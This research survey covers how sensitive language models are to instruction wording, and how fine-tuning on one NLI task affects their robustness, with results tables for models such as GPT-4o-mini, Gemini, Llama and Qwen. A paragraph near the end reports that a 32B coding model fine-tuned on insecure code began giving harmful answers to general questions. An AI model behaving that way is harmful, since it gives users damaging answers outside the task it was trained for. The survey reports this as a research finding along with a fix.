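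On BIG-Bench, training a soft prompt on paraphrases with this penalty raised accuracy with new phrasings from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca 7B and from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5 3B. The accuracy gap between familiar and new phrasings shrank from 4.7 points to 1.3 for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. Without the penalty, a soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases gained at most 0.2 points. Training all the weights instead lowered Flan-T5's accuracy with new phrasings to about 43%, with or without the penalty.

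The method should work by making the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions more alike. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. In Flan-T5, representations of new instructions moved closer to those of familiar ones in three of four groups of tasks, and the group with the largest shift also had the largest gain in accuracy.

### Training on garbled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tried a cruder approach, which was to damage the training instructions. They used six kinds of noise:

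- deleting common function words such as "the" and "of"
- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words with BERT's guesses
- inserting extra words chosen by BERT
- misspelling a quarter of the words

They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 123,000 examples, with noise in anywhere from none to all of the instructions. The table compares those two extremes on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The first two columns of scores are for clean test instructions, and the last two are for tests in which every instruction was noisy:

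| Test | Model | Clean test, clean training | Clean test, noisy training | Noisy test, clean training | Noisy test, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen 7B | 74.3 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 8B | 65.8 | 66.0 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen 72B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| MMLU | Llama 70B | 78.1 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| BBH | Qwen 7B | 66.8 | 66.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| BBH | Llama 8B | 63.0 | 66.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
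| BBH | Qwen 72B | 83.8 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| BBH | Llama 70B | 81.8 | 81.7 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 7B | 80.6 | 80.0 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 58.4 | 58.4 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 72B | 90.0 | 90.2 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 70B | 82.3 | 82.0 | 47.5 | 48.8 |

Noisy training usually improved scores on noisy tests, but only slightly. With clean training, noise in the test lowered scores by 17 points on average, and noisy training recovered 0.7 points. The largest gain, 3.2 points for Qwen 7B on BBH, still left the model below the 54.9 it scored without instruction tuning.

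Some of the lost accuracy may be impossible to recover, because deleting or replacing a word can remove information needed for the answer. The GSM8K scores may also be unreliable, because Qwen 7B trained on clean data scored 12.6 when a quarter of the test instructions were noisy but 44.6 when all of them were. This looks like a scoring error in the partly noisy tests.

More surprisingly, the noise did little harm on clean tests. In a separate experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama 8B on instructions with their words in completely random order. It scored 62.3 on BBH and 58.0 on GSM8K, compared with 60.9 and 56.0 after training on the intact instructions. The differences are about the size of the variation between runs, so the shuffling probably didn't help. As with ALBERT's irrelevant templates, the model could apparently learn from the inputs and answers without a coherent instruction.

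### Do recent models still depend on wording?

Instruction tuning doesn't reliably make a model less sensitive to wording. Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much misspellings, rewordings and changes of format affected their models. The standard loss often left a model more sensitive than before instruction tuning, and putting less weight on the answer tokens reduced sensitivity. They also report that the standard loss produced the least sensitive model in only 1 of 15 comparisons, but that is no worse than chance, as with their accuracy results.

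Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 templates. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when it was scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another model compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across templates was only half a point. Webson and Pavlick also scored models by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, as did Sun and colleagues, so the scoring could have inflated some of the differences they found. However, Sun and colleagues reported that requiring an exact match usually gave the same accuracy.

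Even when a model's average score is stable across prompt templates, its answers to individual questions can change. When people checked a sample of the answers in Hua and colleagues' study, 27% of the questions had a correct answer with some templates and a wrong one with others. For example, if a model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 of a four-question test right with one template and questions 2, 3 and 4 right with another, it scores 75% both times, but its results on questions 1 and 4 depend on the template.

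In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on many templates and tested them on 11 unseen datasets. On average, an estimated 54% of the sensitivity to wording depended on the particular example, so it would not show up in a comparison of the best and worst templates. On ANLI, the share was over 70%. The main score was ROUGE-L, which penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, so Hua and colleagues' criticism may apply here too.

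Sadrieh also found that different phrasings of the same examples pulled 57% of the trained weights in conflicting directions. One remedy is to drop the smallest gradients, then average only those that agree with the majority direction. If a weight's gradients from three phrasings are 3, 2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.3, but the average of the two that agree is 2.5. In the two smallest models, this kind of merging nearly halved the variation between phrasings with little loss of accuracy. A consistency penalty similar to Sun and colleagues' made outputs more alike on the training tasks, but not on new ones.

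Tests with automatically checkable requirements avoid most of the scoring problem. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 46 models 541 tasks, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, each with an original prompt and three rephrasings. GPT-5, the most reliable model, met the requirements on 95.9% of the original prompts. It met them on all four versions for 90.4% of tasks, so for 5.5% it succeeded with the original wording but failed with at least one rephrasing. Qwen3-0.6B scored 58.0% on the original prompts and 41.4% on all four versions.

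Results from late 2026 are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable overall shift in four models' decisions on 262 paraphrased prompts, though individual decisions could have changed in ways that cancelled out. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found low agreement when models graded text using paraphrased instructions. Human raters scored those paraphrases an average of 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so slight differences in meaning could explain some of the disagreement.

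### Ignoring the wording or following the instruction?

A model that follows instructions should give the same answer when only the wording changes, and a different answer when a change in meaning calls for one. A model whose answers depend little on the instruction can meet the first requirement but will fail the second.

In Webson and Pavlick's zero-shot tests, T0++ scored 78% on RTE with the template "Are we justified in saying" the hypothesis, and also 78% with "Is that grammatically correct?" Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would say "yes" each time and score 52.7%. T0++'s accuracy was stable because it kept judging entailment when the prompt was about grammar.

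People sometimes ignore odd prompts too. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers similar templates with easy sentence pairs. When the template contained an irrelevant complaint about grammar, people gave the correct NLI answer 79% of the time, about as often as the models. A model's success with an irrelevant template is therefore poor evidence that it handles instructions differently from a person.

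People and most of the models responded differently to misleading templates. Webson and colleagues chose sentence pairs for which the template's question and the NLI question had opposite answers. When the template asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered that question, while T0++ and GPT-4 always gave the NLI answer. GPT-4 was closer to people on the misleading templates overall, but its results varied a lot from one template to another.

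Familiar wording can matter more than correct meaning. On seven BIG-Bench datasets, Sun and colleagues found that Flan-T5 11B did better on average with an instruction for the wrong task that it had seen in training than with a new instruction for the right task. Both instructions called for the same form of answer.

Some of Dong and colleagues' prompts come closer to testing both abilities. Besides rephrasing each task, they changed its requirement where possible, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. GPT-5 succeeded on the original and all three changed versions in 88.7% of cases, close to its 90.4% for rephrasings. So it could usually adjust to a new requirement as well as to new wording, at least when the requirement was simple enough for a program to check.

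## Do current language models still lose robustness when fine-tuned on one task?

Fine-tuning on one task can still make a large language model less robust, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on SNLI. Both models got much better at SNLI and worse at harder inference tests. Part of the drop may have come from the models no longer reasoning before they answered. No study appears to have run a similar test on a model released in 2026.

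### Before and after 10,000 examples

Customers can fine-tune these models through the companies' online services, where they supply the data but can't change the loss. This rules out methods such as penalties toward the starting weights. Stacey and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 SNLI examples with the default settings and averaged the results over five runs. They tested it on SNLI and on 11 other test sets, and called a set hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. The table shows accuracy, with averages for the six hard sets and the five easier ones:

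| Test | GPT-4o-mini, before | GPT-4o-mini, after | Gemini, before | Gemini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 (hard) | 77.0 | 66.0 | 79.7 | 72.7 |
| COPA-NLI (hard) | 63.6 | 56.2 | 92.3 | 75.8 |
| INLI, implied (hard) | 60.8 | 61.4 | 85.1 | 58.8 |
| Average, hard sets | 64.75 | 59.62 | 76.85 | 65.90 |
| MNLI, training genres | 84.6 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 |
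| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| Average, easier sets | 83.03 | 79.63 | 79.15 | 81.38 |

Both models improved on MNLI, where crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in much the same way as for SNLI. The big losses were on tests that researchers built differently. In COPA-NLI, for example, a model must judge whether one event is a more likely cause than another.

Defining "hard" by the fine-tuned model's score exaggerates the drop on the hard sets, because a set is more likely to count as hard if fine-tuning happened to lower the score on it. But average scores also fell across all 11 sets, by 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini.

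Some of the lost accuracy may come from a different definition of entailment rather than a lost ability. The implied part of INLI contains conclusions that a reader would draw but the text doesn't state. In one example, whispers follow a woman down the street as she throws rubbish on her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that her neighbours dislike how she neglects her property. INLI labels this entailment. SNLI's instructions to crowdworkers required an entailed sentence to be definitely true, so a model trained on SNLI could reasonably answer "neutral". This might explain much of Gemini's 26-point fall on the implied part.

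GPT-4o-mini had already lost robustness with 5,000 training examples. It averaged 59.7% on the hard sets, and 59.6% when trained on 20,000. Using 10,000 examples from MNLI, which has more varied text, instead of SNLI didn't prevent the loss, and the average was 56.8%. Gemini's larger drop may be related to its default settings, under which it trained for 13 passes through the data, compared with two for GPT-4o-mini.

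### Did the models lose robustness or stop reasoning?

Before fine-tuning, Stacey and colleagues gave each model three solved examples with written reasoning, so it could reason before answering. They then trained it to give only the answer. The fine-tuned model therefore differs from the original in both its weights and the way it answers.

Results from older chat models show how much the second change can matter. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, introduced Shortcut Suite, which tests models on HANS and on other shortcuts, such as negation words. They didn't fine-tune the models on NLI. They asked for either a direct answer or an answer with reasoning, and did each with and without three solved examples from MNLI. These are accuracies on the HANS non-entailment pairs, averaged over its three parts:

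| Model | Direct | Direct, with examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.5 | 87.5 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.8 | 23.8 | 57.3 | 50.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.1 | 2.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 72.2 | 43.0 |

With three solved examples and no reasoning, Llama 2 70B answered "entailment" for almost every pair. It behaved much like the fine-tuned RoBERTa models of 2021, although its weights hadn't changed, so it couldn't have forgotten anything. Adding reasoning to the examples raised its accuracy on these pairs by 50 points. But reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy both with and without examples, and it made little difference to GPT-4.

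Stacey and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 school mathematics problems, again without written reasoning, and tested it on seven other sets of problems. Average accuracy on those sets rose from 15.9% to 19.1%, but almost all of the gain came from one set. GPT-4o-mini had scored only 22.7% on a standard set of competition problems before training, so it was probably answering without written reasoning then too. If so, fine-tuning caused no overall loss of robustness when the way of answering stayed the same. But mathematics may not have shortcuts like those in NLI.

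A cleaner test would compare the original and fine-tuned models with the same prompt, once with reasoning and once without. Researchers would also need to include reasoning in some of the fine-tuning data, since a model trained only on one-word answers may not reason well when asked to.

Earlier comparisons of fine-tuning with in-context learning also conflict. Stacey and colleagues cite one study in which larger models did better out of distribution after fine-tuning on 16 examples than with 16 examples in the prompt, and another in which fine-tuned models did worse on questions that reversed a learned fact. Boglioni and colleagues note that some studies that found good results for fine-tuning used prompts, so those results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' findings about random classifier heads.

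### Are they still more robust than encoders?

Even after fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did much better on the hard sets than older encoder models. Stacey and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large, one of the strongest encoders, on all 550,000 SNLI examples. It scored 93.1% on SNLI, slightly higher than both fine-tuned models, but averaged 48.4% on the hard sets, 11 points below GPT-4o-mini and 17 below Gemini. Because the SNLI scores are so similar, these gaps approximate differences in effective robustness.

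The gap nearly disappeared on the easier sets, where DeBERTa-large averaged 79.5%, GPT-4o-mini 79.6% and Gemini 81.4%. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the large models may also have seen some of the test sets during their original training.

Some researchers have concluded that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. However, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large encoder beat a GPT-4o-mini that was not fine-tuned in nearly all conditions on SNLI and MNLI text with emoji and other noise. This noise leaves the datasets' usual patterns mostly intact, so a model trained on those patterns can still benefit from them.

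### Choosing harder training examples

Since customers control only the data, Stacey and colleagues tried replacing 15% of the 10,000 SNLI examples with harder ones. They chose the new examples in four ways:

- Uncertain: the fine-tuned model is least sure of the answer.
- Difficult: the original model rates the example as hard on a scale of 1 to 10.
- Joined: three hypotheses about the same premise form one longer hypothesis. It is a contradiction if any part is, otherwise neutral if any part is, and otherwise entailment.
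- Misclassified: the fine-tuned model gets the example wrong.

They measured uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each label. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have an entropy of 1.08, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, so the first example would come well ahead of the second. The table includes two kinds of synthetic data as well:

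| Replacement examples | Hard sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Random | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Uncertain | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Joined | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Difficult | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Misclassified | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Synthetic, short and simple | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Synthetic, long and complex | 60.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning | 64.8 | 83.0 |

Choosing uncertain examples helped most on the hard sets, but the gain of 1.5 points wasn't statistically significant over five runs. With 20 runs, the gain was significant but smaller, at 0.9 points, less than a fifth of the drop caused by fine-tuning.

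Misclassified examples probably failed to help because many had wrong labels. One of the researchers checked 50 examples from each method and disagreed with the labels of 54% of the misclassified ones, 24% of the uncertain ones and 4% of ordinary SNLI examples. A model can misclassify an example because it is hard or because its label is wrong, and this method selects both kinds. Replacing 30% or 45% of the data with uncertain examples gave lower scores on the hard sets than replacing 15%.

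Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, weight examples in a different way. They train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and trust the teacher more on examples where paraphrasing doesn't change its predictions:

weight = exp(−*D* ÷ τ)

*D* is the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions for different versions of an example, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. If τ is 0.5, a *D* of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.82 and a *D* of 1 gives 0.14. With DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen 2.5 models, this weighting method raised average out-of-distribution accuracy on NLI by 4.3 points over ordinary imitation. The student also trains on the paraphrases, which may account for part of the gain.

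This is consistent with the results for uncertain examples, because an example could rank highly under both methods. For instance, a teacher that gives "entailment" a probability of 0.5 for every paraphrase is uncertain but stable.

### Adding synthetic examples

To create the synthetic data, Stacey and colleagues had the original GPT-4o-mini write premises and hypotheses in many styles, from legal contracts to pub conversations. They then had it label each pair eight times and kept only the pairs that got the same label every time.

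Short, simple examples returned the average on the easier sets to its level before fine-tuning but slightly lowered the average on the hard sets. Longer examples, with four-sentence premises and hypotheses that related to more than one part of the premise, helped on both. They raised Gemini's hard-set average from 65.9% to 68.7%, recovering about a quarter of what it had lost. But they lowered the hard-set average of Cohere's Command R from 59.5% to 58.2%. The examples used for Command R came from GPT-4o-mini rather than Command R itself.

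The synthetic labels for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are the original model's own judgements, so training on them may help preserve its behaviour as well as add variety. If so, it would also preserve the model's consistent mistakes, which can't be detected from eight identical answers.

Synthetic data could also reinforce a shortcut if a model that relies on word overlap writes examples in which overlap predicts the label. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy of the model to write MNLI-style examples and other copies with a classifier head to label them. They then trained the classifiers further on 18,020 to 73,080 synthetic examples or the same number of real ones.

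They expected MNLI accuracy to rise and HANS accuracy to fall. This happened only for the classifier that started with 20,000 real examples. HANS accuracy also fell for the classifier that started with the full dataset, but it didn't fall steadily as the synthetic data increased. In most settings, real data helped HANS accuracy more than synthetic data did, or harmed it less.

The data help explain why the effect was weak. Every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise in 3.9% of the synthetic entailment examples, compared with 1.6% of the real ones, but such overlap also became about twice as common in the neutral and contradiction examples. The share of complete-overlap examples labelled entailment therefore rose only from 90% to 92%, so overlap was hardly a better clue to the label than before. When Zhang and Pavlick removed every counterexample, accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailment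 pairs fell towards zero.

### Turning a written rule into a training signal

If the training data don't reveal which rule is correct, a person could simply state it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, use two written rules, one correct and one misleading. Their method, contrastive prior steering, computes the loss on the correct answer three times, using the ordinary prompt (L₀), the prompt with the correct rule in front (L₊) and the prompt with the misleading rule in front (L₋):

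total loss = L₀ + λ × (L₊ − γ × L₋)

The minus sign means training makes the correct answer less likely when the prompt contains the misleading rule. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with the ordinary prompt, 0.7 with the correct rule and 0.5 with the misleading one. With λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.65. If the probability with the misleading rule falls to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.61. The model could keep lowering the loss by pushing that probability towards zero, so the researchers keep γ small and limit the size of each training step.

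AmbiMath is a task whose training data fit two rules equally well. Each of the 200 training examples has two inputs and an answer, such as 13, 17 and 15. The answer is always both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2. The rules give different answers on test pairs such as 17 and 5, where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. A written rule, included in training but not in the test prompts, specifies which input matters but not what to do with it, so the model must still learn the arithmetic from the examples.

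The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B followed the intended rule, depending on which input was supposed to matter:

| Training method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Correct rule in the training prompt | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Both rules in one instruction | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Contrastive loss with the minus sign changed to plus | 60.0% | 84.2% |
| Contrastive loss | 96.3% | 100.0% |

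The two figures for plain fine-tuning add up to 100% because its answers don't depend on the written rule, so each answer is right by one standard and wrong by the other. The fourth method uses the same three prompts and weights as the contrastive loss, so it is good evidence that the minus sign matters. Removing either L₊ or L₋ lowered accuracy, so both extra terms matter too.

### Llama and Qwen on HANS

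Gao, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples and tested them on HANS. The correct rule told the models not to answer "entailment" just because the sentences shared words or phrases. The misleading rule told them to do exactly that. Again, the test prompts had no rule. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Training method | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, familiar genres |
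|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain fine-tuning | 99.9% | 39.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rule in the training prompt | 98.9% | 42.3% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrastive loss | 98.7% | 47.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain fine-tuning | 99.2% | 45.1% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Rule in the training prompt | 99.5% | 43.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive loss | 99.0% | 50.3% | 92.9% |

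After plain fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen still answered "entailment" for more than half of the non-entailment pairs. They did much better than BERT, which got 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of these pairs right on the three parts of HANS in a test by *UNMASK* (2026). But the results don't show that fine-tuning made Llama or Qwen less robust, because Gao, Zhang and colleagues give no HANS scores from before fine-tuning. Both models might already have favoured "entailment" just as strongly.

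The contrastive loss raised non-entailment accuracy by 8.3 points for Llama and 5.2 for Qwen, with little change on MNLI. The models may not have become better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, however. If Qwen's scores for each kind follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give about 87% accuracy after plain fine-tuning and 88% after contrastive training. The loss may therefore have mainly made Qwen more reluctant to answer "entailment", as the correct rule required. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on small differences near 99%.

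The method also requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. The written rules named all three heuristics that HANS tests, so the gains are little evidence that it would work on shortcuts nobody has noticed.

### Word overlap inside newer models

The HANS results leave open whether these models start out with a preference for word overlap. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for one in the internal representations of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both before and after instruction tuning. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. A layer succeeds if

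distance(original, paraphrase) < distance(original, distractor)

and the paraphrase is also closer to the original than to the distractor. Random distances would succeed a third of the time.

The base and instruction-tuned models had similar success rates up to about the middle of the network, but the instruction-tuned models improved faster in later layers. They still failed often on SugarCrepe++, a set of descriptions in which the distractor changes an object, an attribute or a relation. Even models trained specifically to judge similarity of meaning struggled when only a relation changed, such as who does what to whom, which is the kind of difference HANS tests.

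This suggests that word overlap remains easy to extract after instruction tuning. By Lovering and colleagues' account, a model should then easily come to rely on overlap if it helps predict the labels in the fine-tuning data. But Rizwan and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models on a single task. Also, a model can answer questions about two sentences correctly even when one of its layers represents them as similar.

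### Models released in 2026

The before-and-after evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The HANS results after fine-tuning come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 resisted the HANS heuristics much better than smaller chat models. A current model might therefore lose less robustness when fine-tuned, or it might learn a narrow dataset's patterns just as quickly.

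Larger models can pick up unwanted patterns from narrow data. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to general questions. The study treats this as a form of shortcut learning, in which the model learns an incidental property of the dataset along with the task. The study's correction method removed the harmful answers and kept 98% of the model's performance on the task.

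Recent models can also exploit NLI shortcuts without any fine-tuning on the task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from NLI examples and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

share retained = (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

Qwen3.8-27B retained 63% of its advantage on MNLI but only 29% on ANLI, which was designed to avoid easy cues. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 49% on MNLI and 25% on ANLI. These figures correct for a model's tendency to favour one answer when the text is damaged, which would otherwise make the loss look larger.

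The models might have done well on the damaged MNLI examples because they had seen the originals in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 368 new examples, some in MNLI's style and others without its usual cues, such as negation in contradictions. All eight retained more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples, so the cues helped even on sentences the models couldn't have memorised.

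Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, was less affected by the difference between the original datasets. It retained 43% of its advantage on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but these figures come from only 400 examples per task and are not corrected for favoured answers. A before-and-after test of current models would therefore need to check whether fine-tuning on direct answers also removes the benefit of reasoning.
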